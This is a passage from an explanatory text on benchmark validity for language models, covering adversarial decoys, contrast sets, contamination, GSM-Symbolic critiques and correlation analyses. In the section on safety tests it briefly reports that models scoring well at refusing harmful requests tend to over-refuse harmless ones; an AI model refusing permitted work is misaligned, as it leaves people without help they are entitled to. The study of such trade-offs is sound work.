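Across 16 published systems, the average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4 in the worst case, where the program tried up to five decoys on each system and kept the one that lowered F1 the most. With one decoy chosen at random, the average was 46.6. People's F1 fell from 92.6 to 89.2 with a random decoy and to 79.5 in the worst case. The random decoy gives the fairer comparison, because taking the worst of several attempts also penalises people for ordinary slips. A random decoy lowered F1 by about 29 points for the systems and about 3 for people.

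The wrong answers also suggest a shortcut. When a decoy turned a right answer into a wrong one, the four systems that Jia and Liang examined closely took the new answer from the decoy 96.6% of the time. People did so 27.3% of the time. Bad decoys were rare. In a check of 100 of BiDAF's failures, only one decoy could be read as answering the question.

Partial-input baselines had scored low on SQuAD, but the two results don't conflict. Matching words requires both the passage and the question, so removing either one removes this cue as well as information needed to answer. A low partial-input score is therefore not a reason to skip this experiment.

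These HANS and SQuAD scores come from systems that date from 2019 or earlier, and those systems' failures are not evidence about current language models. Both sets of items have also been public for years, so a current model might score high partly because it was trained on them.

### Items chosen because a model fails them

Keeping the decoy that lowers a system's score most makes a test harder, but it also makes comparisons between systems unfair. Suppose systems A and B each answer 80% of the items correctly and their mistakes are unrelated. If a researcher keeps only the items that A misses, A will score 0 and B will still score 80%, although they are equally good.

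Something similar happened in another of Jia and Liang's experiments. Their program searched for ten words, in any order, that would lower a particular system's score when added to the passage. They then gave the same altered passages to other systems.

| System the words were chosen to mislead | F1 of Match-LSTM | F1 of BiDAF |
|---|---|---|
| None (original passages) | 71.4 | 75.5 |
| Match-LSTM | 7.6 | 57.1 |
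| BiDAF | 58.4 | 4.8 |

Read alone, either the Match-LSTM row or the BiDAF row would make the system it is named for look far less robust than the other. The grammatical decoys transferred better between systems. Those chosen against Match-LSTM lowered its score to 27.3 and BiDAF's to 40.3, so they exposed a weakness that the systems shared but still exaggerated the difference between them.

The same caution applies to any benchmark whose makers kept only the items that an existing model got wrong.

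### Contrast sets

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to change items without consulting a model. A contrast set is a group of items made by editing one test item slightly, usually so that the right answer changes. Experts on the dataset, preferably its makers, write the edits. In a dataset on the order of events, for instance, they changed "once she was picked as a NASA astronaut" to "before she was picked as a NASA astronaut". In a dataset of arguments, they changed a proposal that pupils should wear uniforms into a proposal to ban them, so an argument against the proposal became an argument for it. These edits keep most of the wording, including any cues it contains.

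They gave a system credit for a group only if it got the original and every edited version right, and they called this measure consistency. It helps expose systems that miss the edit. If two items in a pair have opposite answers, a system unaffected by the edit gives the same answer to both, so it gets 50% of the items right but none of the pairs. A system that guesses at random gets 25% of the pairs right on average.

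Consistency is a stricter measure than accuracy. If a system gets 90% of items right and its mistakes are unrelated, it will get every item right in 81% of pairs and 59% of groups of five. A fall from 90% accuracy to 59% consistency would therefore not be a sign of a shortcut. Researchers should compare a system's consistency with that of another system, or of people, on the same groups.

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets. For four of these, they also tested themselves, with each person answering only items that someone else had written.

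| Dataset | What it tests | System, original | System, edited | System, consistency | People, original | People, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | whether a film review is positive | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM | whether an argument supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Quoref | finding what an expression in a passage refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
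| ROPES | applying a passage to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

On IMDb, people did almost as well on the edited reviews as on the originals, so harder or less clear reviews are unlikely to explain the system's drop of nearly ten points. On Quoref, people's scores fell by 6.8 points and the system's by 15.1, so part of the system's drop may come from harder or less clear questions.

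The system's score fell most on DROP, a reading test that involves counting and arithmetic, from 79.9 to 54.2. People were not tested on it, and the editors had made some questions harder by adding reasoning steps. The extra steps were probably not the main cause of the fall, though, because the system scored higher on those questions (67.5) than on ones where only the order of events had changed (47.3).

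Passing such a test proves less than failing it. Experts can write only a few of the possible edits to an item, so a system may get the whole group right and still fail on an edit nobody thought of.

### Gaps in the training data

A system may also fail changed items because its training data contained nothing like them. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) proposed a check for this in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*. They trained a system further on a few changed items, then tested it on other changed items and on the original test.

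Liu and colleagues tried this on NLI items from an earlier study. Some hypotheses ended with the pointless words "and true is true", and others with "and false is not true". After training on only 100 examples of either kind, ESIM recovered more than 90% of the performance it had lost on that kind, and it still did well on MNLI. Liu and colleagues concluded that these items had mostly exposed a lack of variety in MNLI. Extra training helped little with misspelled words or very long premises. They took this as a sign of a weakness in the systems themselves.

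On items about numbers, ESIM recovered completely after training on 100 examples but did worse on MNLI. It had probably not learned arithmetic from so few examples. The changed items had their own shortcut, since nearly all the hypotheses with "more than" or "less than" were labeled neutral. Partly for this reason, three simple rules were enough to get more than 80% of the items right.

Retraining on decoys had a similar effect in Jia and Liang's experiments. It raised BiDAF's F1 on passages with decoys from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they moved the decoy to the beginning of the passage and used different false answers, the retrained system scored 39.2, compared with 34.3 without retraining. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and the usual false answers.

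The evidence from HANS is more mixed. After McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 similar pairs to the training data, BERT got almost all of HANS right and did no worse on MNLI. DA, which can't use word order, still got only 26% of the non-entailed overlap items right. The team also trained BERT with some kinds of sentence left out of the added data. When they left out passive sentences that entailed the hypothesis but kept those that didn't, BERT got none of the missing kind right, probably because it had learned that a passive premise means "not entailed". But on a separate test that compares cats and dogs in similar words, its accuracy on non-entailed items rose from 28% to 73% for short items, though only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

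So a quick recovery should be tested on a second set of changed items, built differently, before anyone calls it a repair. Even a real repair shows only that a system of this design can learn the distinction, and anyone who uses the system as first trained will still get the wrong answers.

### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) varies the items in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. It turns 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and generates 50 new versions of each. The solution steps stay the same, so a model that can work out the original should be able to work out the new versions, while one that memorised the original, or matched it to similar problems in its training data, might not.

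Most of the 25 models did worse on the new versions. Gemma2-9b fell from 87.0% to 79.1% and Phi-3.5-mini from 88.0% to 82.1%, but GPT-4o fell only from 95.0% to 94.9%. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models of the time could not reason logically and instead imitated solutions from their training data.

Adding two more clauses to some problems lowered GPT-4o's score from 94.9% to 88.0%, and that of the instruction-trained version of Gemma2-9b from 79.1% to 41.8%. This is weak evidence for a shortcut because the change did not keep everything else the same. A longer problem gives a solver more chances to make a mistake, whether or not it is reasoning.

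In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov questioned the main result. They pointed out that a model can choose the right steps and still add wrongly, and that scores on sets of 100 problems will vary by several points anyway. The template printed as an example also could not produce the original problem, which has 62 toys in all, because it allows only totals between 100 and 500. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would do all three sums correctly 86.6% of the time with numbers close to the originals, but 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers. That 4.5-point difference is close to the model's actual loss of 5.9 points, but it comes from a single template, and the estimated difference for a Llama model was under one point.

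The two sides also disagree about whether to treat the original score as exact. Mirzadeh and colleagues did so when they tested whether the 50 new scores differed from it. But the original score comes from only 100 problems, and a score of 87% on that many has a 95% confidence interval of nearly 7 points either way. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledged that under their critics' assumptions the differences would not be statistically significant.

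Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-ran 20 of the open models and compared each problem with its own variants to account for differences in difficulty between problems. Only eight models showed a significant change. The new problems tended to contain larger numbers, and accounting for this removed the significance in four of the eight. For two models, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the only explanation they could find was patterns learned from the training data.

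A result that isn't statistically significant may still be a real drop that 100 original problems are too few to detect. The evidence supports saying that some small models from 2024 did worse when the numbers changed, partly because the new numbers were bigger, but it no longer supports a general claim about language models.

### Irrelevant details and a test from 2026

Mirzadeh and colleagues found much larger losses on GSM-NoOp, a variant in which they added a detail that should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct answer is 190, but two of the models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. On such problems, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1% for GPT-4o and from 92.7% to 77.4% for o1-preview, the best of the models.

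Some of the details are less clearly irrelevant than the size of the kiwis. Another problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins, "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The accepted answer includes the donated items, and the models left them out. But a person could reasonably wonder why the question mentions the donation.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a March 2026 test of this objection. It used new items because the original GSM-NoOp problems had not been released. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an irrelevant detail for each of 945 usable problems, and GPT-5.5 judged whether each detail was in fact irrelevant. GPT-5.5 passed only 117 of them. For example, it passed a discount for buying 50 or more anchors, in a problem about a smaller order, but rejected a remark that an item had cost €12 the month before.

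On the unfiltered problems, the losses were close to those in the original study. On the 117 problems that passed the filter, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o lost between 0 and 2 points, which was indistinguishable from no loss. GPT-4o's result is the most informative because the version tested, from August 2024, was current at the time of the original study. Its recovery therefore can't be due to progress since then and must be due to the items.

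It is less certain that ambiguity was the reason. A language model might label a detail ambiguous because it is the kind that misleads language models, in which case the filter would have removed difficult problems along with unclear ones. When Claude Opus 4.6 judged the problems instead, it kept 36% of them rather than 12%, but the losses still disappeared. Having a panel of people answer both the rejected and the accepted problems would help settle this. Until then, the large losses on GSM-NoOp are poor evidence that the models of 2024 couldn't reason, and even weaker evidence that later models can't.

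### What each pattern of results supports

The following rules assume that the researchers named the cue before they saw the results.

| Result on the changed items | What it supports |
|---|---|
| People do much worse too | The items are harder or unclear; no conclusion about a shortcut until someone fixes them |
| People do well, and the system gives the wrong answers that the cue predicts | The system relies on the cue for items like these |
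| People do well, and the system makes assorted mistakes | The change is hard for the system, for reasons still unknown |
| The system does well on both kinds of item | It doesn't depend on this cue here, though it may use others |
| A little training closes the gap, also on changed items of a different design | The original training data lacked such items, and the system can learn from them |
| A little training closes the gap only on items of the same design | The system may have learned a new shortcut |
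| The researchers chose the items because one system failed them | That system has a weakness, but the scores don't show how it ranks against others |

Even a clear failure on the changed items doesn't show how much of the original score came from the shortcut, because that depends on how often the cue appears in the original items. In MNLI's training set, every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise in only 2,419 of 392,702 pairs, or about 0.6%. If the test set is similar, the strict overlap rule applies to very few of its items, and BERT's 84% must have come almost entirely from something else. That could include a looser rule, such as favouring entailment when many of the words match, which HANS doesn't test. HANS does show that BERT, as trained on MNLI in 2019, usually failed to distinguish who did what to whom when all the words matched.

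## Repeating the test with new items and new kinds of text

Items altered to oppose a cue help explain why a system gets answers right, but they don't show whether its score would hold on new, ordinary items. To find out, researchers have to repeat the test with such items. They can write them by the original procedure from the same kind of text, which tests the generalisation step in Kane's chain, or apply that procedure to a different kind of text, which tests extrapolation.

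Repeating a test with new items can reveal different failures from repeating it with new kinds of text. Liao and colleagues call a failure internal if it undermines the result on the benchmark itself. For instance, about 10% of the test images in CIFAR-100, an image-recognition benchmark, had duplicates in the training set. A failure is external if the result is sound but doesn't carry over to related problems, as when a model that diagnoses pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays does worse at a hospital with different equipment.

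The design comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 benchmarks by following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Years of tuning models against the old test sets don't seem to be the cause, since the newest models should then have lost the most, and they didn't. The new images were probably a little harder. A drop on new items is therefore hard to interpret unless someone has checked that they are no harder than the old ones.

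### Contamination, repeated tuning and practice at the task

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, applied the design to SQuAD and split the difference between two scores into three parts. Let S be a system's score on the original test and S′ its score on the new one. Let D be the score it would get on an unlimited supply of items like the original ones, and D′ the same for items like the new ones. Then

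S − S′ = (S − D) + (D − D′) + (D′ − S′)

S − D is large if the system has adapted to the particular items in the original test. D − D′ is the effect of changing the kind of item. D′ − S′ is due to chance in which new items were selected, and it shrinks as the new test grows. If the new items are produced in nearly the same way as the original ones, D and D′ are nearly equal, so a large drop on a large new test suggests that the original score was inflated.

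People often use "contamination" for anything that inflates a score, but new items expose only some of the causes.

| Cause | What happened | Score on new items of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The model trained on the test items, or on close copies | Falls, if the model learned the answers |
| Repeated tuning | Researchers tried many versions and kept those that did best on this test set | Falls |
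| Training on the test task | The model trained on other items with the same format or subject | Stays about the same |

Training on the test task raises D along with S, so writing more items in the same format cannot reveal it.

### GSM1k: new problems in the style of GSM8K

The variants in GSM-Symbolic came from existing GSM8K problems. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) instead paid people to write new problems for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Each annotator saw three GSM8K problems and wrote another that took about the same number of steps. A different annotator solved it without seeing the answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers disagreed. Since models tend to do worse with large numbers, the team also dropped problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K. The 1,205 problems that remained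 from 2,108 drafts make up GSM1k.

The two sets seem well matched. People asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Fourteen people given 15 minutes for each test solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. Scores varied by about one problem from person to person, so fourteen people are too few to rule out a small difference in difficulty, but there is no sign that the GSM1k problems were much harder.

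The largest drop in score from GSM8K to GSM1k was about 8 points. Models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size and release, and Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama showed the same pattern more weakly. The leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, scored about the same on both.

Consistency within a family matters because the drop for any one model is measured imprecisely. With about 1,200 problems in each test, a model that can solve 80% of either kind could easily score three points lower on one test by chance. Chance is much less likely to produce such a drop in nearly every model in a family.

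Phi-2 scored about 6 points lower on the new problems in GSM1k but still solved more than half of them, so a drop of several points doesn't mean that a model is only reproducing memorized answers.

The GSM1k team also tested whether contamination explained the drops. A model usually assigns higher probability to text it was trained on, so the team measured the probability each model assigned to the GSM8K test items. Models that assigned the items higher probability tended to lose more accuracy on GSM1k, with a rank correlation of 0.36, but there were clear exceptions. One of the models with the largest drops, a version of Mistral trained with an automatic grader for mathematical reasoning, didn't assign the items especially high probability. The team suspected that information about GSM8K's solutions had reached the model through the grader. Conversely, the Llemma models lost almost no accuracy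 on the new problems, even though their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data.

Two things could explain why the leading models' scores did not drop on GSM1k. Their developers may have kept GSM8K out of the training data, or the models may have seen it but been able to solve such problems anyway. Zhang, Da and colleagues favoured the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Memorised answers raise a score only on problems that the model would otherwise miss, so a model that can solve 95% of new problems can gain at most five points from having seen the whole test. A good result on GSM1k therefore supports a claim about ability but does not show that the training data were clean.

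### What contamination checks can detect

A developer who has the training data can search it for benchmark items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 benchmark items to find shared passages, near-duplicates and items with the same meaning. The search by meaning is needed because string comparison misses paraphrases. It can also miss a dataset derived from a benchmark, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) points out in a review of earlier work.

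Even an exact match between test text and training data may be harmless. For example, if a BoolQ passage appears in the training data without its yes-or-no question, the model was trained on part of the item but not on the answer.

Outsiders usually have nothing to search. According to Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, most developers publish no figures on how much of their test data the model trained on, and third parties can't measure the overlap directly. They have to look for symptoms instead:

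- They can ask the model to complete a test item from its first few words. An exact completion of a long, unusual item is good evidence that the model has seen it. A failure proves little, because a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it.
- They can measure how probable the model finds the items, if the developer makes those probabilities available. A simple, conventional item may be probable even if the model never saw it.
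- They can write new items. A drop shows that the original score was too high for items of this kind, provided that the new items are equally hard, but it doesn't separate contamination from repeated tuning.

None of these checks can prove that a model's training data were free of a benchmark. New items are still the most useful check for someone reporting a score, because they measure how much the score was inflated, whatever the cause. But new items can also leak, since researchers normally have to send a company the questions to test its model. The GSM1k team held a few problems back in case this exposed the rest.

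### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared training on the test task to training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. Nobody had cheated, but the results partly reflected preparation for those conditions. Similarly, some language model developers include questions and answers in the initial training data, and others choose that data by testing which mixture does best on benchmarks.

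The study covered 56 base models, which are models that have not had a separate round of training to follow instructions. The researchers estimated how much better the newer ones did for the same amount of computation, using this equation:

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + error

C is the computation used in training, c is the point at which models begin to do better than chance, and r is the score for guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for earlier ones, so θ is the average advantage of the newer models. θ was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

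The researchers then trained every model further on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and θ fell to about half a point on both benchmarks, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

To test whether contamination could explain the original gap, the researchers kept the questions and changed the format. ARC and HellaSwag are usually scored by checking which possible answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the text. Scored this way, newer and older models differed by about a point at most. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a choice, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Scoring MMLU by the probability of each continuation almost removed the newer models' lead.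 If the newer models had simply memorised the questions and answers, they should have kept an advantage in both formats. Much of the apparent progress on MMLU was therefore progress at answering multiple-choice questions, which is weak evidence that the newer models knew more.

The conclusion is less clear for GSM8K, because training on 600,000 mathematics problems may teach a model mathematics as well as familiarize it with the format. Equal scores afterwards therefore show that older models could learn the skill, but not that they already had it. A company that will train a model further on its own documents should use the scores after equal preparation, while one that will use the model as released needs the ordinary score, regardless of how the model was trained to reach it.

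Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found a similar effect with much less outside data. They trained each model on one solved example, then on the benchmark's questions without the answers, rewarding answers that matched the majority of the model's own attempts. In published results, specialised versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B had scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model, but this preparation removed nearly all of that lead. Models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept an advantage, so preparation did not account for every gain.

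### Words shared with the training data

A model can also benefit from training text that merely resembles the benchmark. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, measured the resemblance by comparing how often each word appears in the two:

cross-entropy = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)

Q(w) is the share of the benchmark's words that are w, and P(w) is the share of the training data's words that are w. A word that makes up one in 1,000 training words contributes about 10 bits each time it appears in the benchmark, and a word that makes up one in a million contributes about 20. The cross-entropy is the average of these contributions over the benchmark's words, so it is lower when the most frequent words in the benchmark are also common in the training data.

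They trained models from scratch on different collections of web text, keeping the method and the amount of text the same. On all ten benchmarks in the main comparison, models scored higher when they were trained on text with lower cross-entropy. This is limited evidence, because there were only three or four collections to rank, and they differed in quality and subject as well as in vocabulary.

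In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues took one collection at a time, kept the 20% of documents whose words best matched seven benchmarks, and trained new models on them. In one comparison, these models' average accuracy on the seven benchmarks was 4.1 points higher than that of models trained on random documents from the same collection. The gain was still 3.4 points after the team removed documents that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark item. Scores on four other benchmarks changed much less. Copied items can't easily explain this pattern, but documents chosen for their words will also tend to cover the same subjects as the benchmarks.

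The models were small by current standards and had not been trained to follow instructions. The measure also failed to predict results on grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English. Where the measure does work, it gives a reason to expect scores to hold on new items of the same kind, which share the old vocabulary, and to fall on texts that use other words.

### SQuAD questions about news, Reddit posts and product reviews

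Miller and colleagues repeated the SQuAD test with both new items and new kinds of text. They obtained code from the original team and made four new test sets, giving crowdworkers the same instructions, interface and inflation-adjusted pay. One set used Wikipedia articles from the original list of 10,000, as they stood in mid-2016. The other three used *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products, with passages about as long as SQuAD's.

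The researchers ran more than 100 systems from the SQuAD leaderboard on the new questions, with the settings their developers had submitted. They also answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, after practising on 500 from the training data. The table shows how far F1 fell from SQuAD 1.1, where the researchers scored 95.1.

| New test set | Articles, posts or reviews | Questions | Average fall, systems | Fall, people |
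|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 48 | 7,938 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| *New York Times* | 797 | 10,065 | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 1,969 | 9,803 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 1,909 | 9,885 | 17.4 | 3.0 |

The systems scored almost as well on new Wikipedia questions as on the original ones, and their scores on the two sets lay close to a straight line. If years of tuning had inflated the original scores, the top systems, which were mostly the latest, should have fallen furthest below that line. Three systems did have suspiciously high scores on SQuAD's public development set compared with their scores on the secret test set, because their developers had trained them on the development set.

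The new Wikipedia set also serves as a control for the other three. People lost 2.7 points on it, which suggests that the new questions were slightly harder or their accepted answers less consistent. People did about as well on Reddit and Amazon as on the new Wikipedia set, and better on the *Times*. The systems averaged about 12 points lower on Reddit than on the new Wikipedia set, and about 16 points lower on Amazon. Harder questions are unlikely to be the main reason, since people's scores did not show a similar drop.

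One system, BERT-Large, had an F1 of 92.7 on SQuAD, 90.8 on the new Wikipedia questions and 80.8 on the Amazon reviews. These scores support the claim that it finds answers in Wikipedia paragraphs with an F1 of about 91, but the Amazon score contradicts the broader claim that it does so in English text. Someone who had run only the Wikipedia replication might have called the result robust and made the broader claim.

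Miller and colleagues attributed the losses to the source text alone because the procedure stayed the same, but a different text also leads workers to ask different questions. About a fifth of the sampled Amazon and Reddit questions required world knowledge to connect their wording with the passage, compared with 8% in SQuAD. Differences in the reasoning required explained almost none of the loss, and differences in answer type or sentence structure explained little, so these comparisons did not identify which feature of a product review made it hard.

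Training on more varied data sometimes helped. Delphi, a system trained on six question-answering datasets, beat every SQuAD system on Reddit and Amazon, although many others trained on the same six gained little. All of these systems date from 2020 or earlier, so the size of their losses is weak evidence about current language models, which train on far more kinds of text. Like SQuAD's questions, the new ones came from crowdworkers, and real users might ask different questions.

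### Stable rankings and stable scores

When researchers repeat a test on other kinds of text, the systems' scores can change while their ranking stays the same.

| System | Original | Text 1 | Text 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 78 | 76 |
| B | 86 | 74 | 79 |
| C | 80 | 68 | 66 |

On text 1 every system loses 12 points, so A no longer scores 90 but still does better than B. On text 2, neither is true. Researchers often summarise such comparisons with Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs of systems in the same order minus the number in reverse order, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for text 1. For text 2, where A and B swap places and the other two pairs keep their order, it is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33.

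Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, argued in the essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that rankings are benchmarks' main contribution to science, because they often carry over to new data when scores do not. Evidence for this comes from *ImageNot* (2024), a dataset of noisy web images whose makers matched ImageNet's size but tried to make everything else as different as possible. When researchers trained the best-known model designs of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. This result supports claims about which design learns best when each can train on the new data. It is weaker evidence about finished models, which people usually apply to new text without retraining.

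In the SQuAD replications, existing systems mostly kept their order, but the top systems sometimes changed places. XLNet and a variant called XLNet-123 scored 95.1 and 94.9 on SQuAD, but that 0.2-point gap did not predict their order on Amazon, where they scored 81.7 and 85.7. XLNet fell from first place to fifth, while XLNet-123 stayed second. AllenNLP's BiDAF, an older system that trailed XLNet by 18 points on the original test, stayed far behind it on both Wikipedia and Amazon. On the *Times*, XLNet lost about 40 points of exact match but only about 10 of F1, which suggests that it often found roughly the right place but selected slightly the wrong words.

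Hardt thinks rankings of language models are less dependable than those of the ImageNet period, partly because developers prepare their models to different degrees. Zhang (2026) reports an average τ of 0.52 between pairs of benchmarks, across 61 language models and 24 benchmarks. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks rank about 76% of pairs of models in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026), Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt gave every model the same training for each benchmark before testing it, and the rankings agreed much more closely. Wang and Heckel found the same effect for GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematics problems. Rankings on GSM8K and a variant in a similar format already agreed before the training.

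Combining many tasks into one ranking adds another source of instability, which Hardt illustrates with weak models that change the order of the leaders. Suppose a leaderboard averages ranks over two tasks. Model A ranks first on one and second on the other, and model B does the reverse, so they tie at 1.5. Then a weaker model C is added, and it ranks between A and B on the first task and last on the second. B's average rank worsens to 2 while A's stays at 1.5, although neither model has changed. Averaging scores, as GLUE does, avoids this particular problem.

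The middle of a ranking is usually the least stable part. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models by how often they gave unsafe answers, using several benchmarks and scoring methods. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their positions, but one model from the middle moved by up to nine places.

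## Comparing the score with scores on other tests

A benchmark can rank models in the same order on new items and new kinds of text without measuring the ability it is named for. If larger models do better at everything, a reasoning test and a spelling test might both rank models by size. Researchers investigate this by giving many models many tests and recording the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each test.

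Such a table can provide evidence of convergent validity, which means that a test agrees with other tests of the same construct, and of discriminant validity, which means that it agrees less with tests of different constructs. It can also provide evidence of criterion validity, the degree to which a score predicts a separate outcome. For a benchmark of social common sense, the steps would be:

1. Before looking at any scores, write down which tests should agree with the benchmark and which should agree less.
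2. Add controls, which are tests that share the benchmark's format but not its subject, such as multiple-choice questions on algebra.
3. Run the same models on every test and calculate the correlation between each pair of tests. Most researchers use Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.
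4. Remove the part of each correlation that general ability explains.
5. Fit a prediction to some of the models and try it on the rest. It is best to leave out whole families, because models from the same family resemble one another.

### Removing general ability from a correlation

A partial correlation estimates how closely two tests agree among models of equal general ability. For tests A and B and a general measure G, it is

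(r_AB − r_AG × r_BG) / √((1 − r_AG²)(1 − r_BG²))

where r_AB is the correlation between A and B, and so on. Suppose that A and B correlate at 0.80, and that each correlates at 0.85 with an average over many other benchmarks. Then the partial correlation is

(0.80 − 0.7225) / (1 − 0.7225) = 0.28

If the two tests had only general ability in common, they would still correlate at 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.7225. The observed correlation of 0.80 is only a little higher, so it is weak evidence that the tests share anything more specific.

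A small error in the correlation between A and B can change the partial correlation a lot. If A and B had correlated at 0.75, the partial correlation would be 0.10, and at 0.85 it would be 0.46. With 23 models, the 95% interval is about 0.58 to 0.91 for a correlation of 0.80 and about −0.16 to 0.63 for a partial correlation of 0.28, so a study of that size could easily miss a real connection.

A poor measure of general ability leaves some of that ability in the result. But if reasoning is a large part of what makes a model good at everything, removing general ability also removes much of the reasoning the test was supposed to measure.

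### Tests that share a name and tests that share a format

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped these by what their makers meant to measure. They dropped eight that hardly separated the models or had formatting problems, and compared the models' rankings on the other 48.

Scores on reasoning tests correlated with one another, but they correlated about as strongly with scores on knowledge tests. The models' answers to individual reasoning and knowledge questions could also be predicted almost as well from one estimated ability as from two. So the reasoning tests have convergent validity but little discriminant validity, and a high score on one is poor evidence that a model reasons well rather than knows a lot.

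Many safety tests had the opposite problem. Model rankings on different tests of bias, or of refusing harmful requests, were often barely correlated. Because "bias" may cover several unrelated things, Desai and colleagues don't conclude from this that the tests are badly made. As predicted, though, models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on benchmarks that check whether models also refuse harmless ones.

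Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format predicted agreement between scores about twice as strongly as a shared construct did. When the team divided formats only into tests scored by a language model and all others, a shared construct no longer predicted agreement. Scores on two multiple-choice tests of reasoning may therefore agree partly because some models are better at multiple choice, which is why step 2 includes controls in the same format.

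The team also found that accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests, by 0.15 on average. BBQ may therefore be mislabelled as a bias test. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. The team did not control for general ability, so the correlations may mean only that better models get more BBQ items right. Either way, a rise in BBQ accuracy is weak evidence that a developer has made a model less biased, though recent commercial releases often report no other bias score.

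Someone with a new test can make the same comparison on a smaller scale, but the comparison needs more models than people tend to use. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) adapts three psychological tests for language models and pairs each with an existing benchmark that should demand the same ability. The correlations were 0.87, 0.43 and 0.24, and only the first was statistically significant. That correlation came from six models, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.99. The average of the new tests correlated at 0.86 with an average of 11 general benchmarks, which is higher than the correlations for two of the three matched pairs. The comparisons used ten models or fewer, too few to establish the paper's conclusion that its tests measure distinct abilities.

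### Whether commonsense benchmarks predict other tasks

Makers of commonsense benchmarks want to measure the everyday background knowledge that people rarely put into words. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested whether models that do well on these benchmarks also do well on other tasks that need such knowledge. They ran 23 open models from six families (Llama 3, Gemma 2, Pythia, OPT, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral) with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Each model took 19 tests:

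- four commonsense benchmarks: HellaSwag, Social IQa, WinoGrande (working out what an ambiguous word refers to) and Physical IQA (how everyday objects behave)
- a revised version of each, which researchers had filtered or paraphrased to remove known flaws
- three controls: questions on English grammar, questions on mathematics and logic from a corrected MMLU, and the hardest part of GPQA
- eight "downstream" tasks, which call for common sense in richer contexts

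In every test, the model's answer was the option it gave the highest probability. The scoring on four tasks also adjusted for answers that the model favours regardless of the question.

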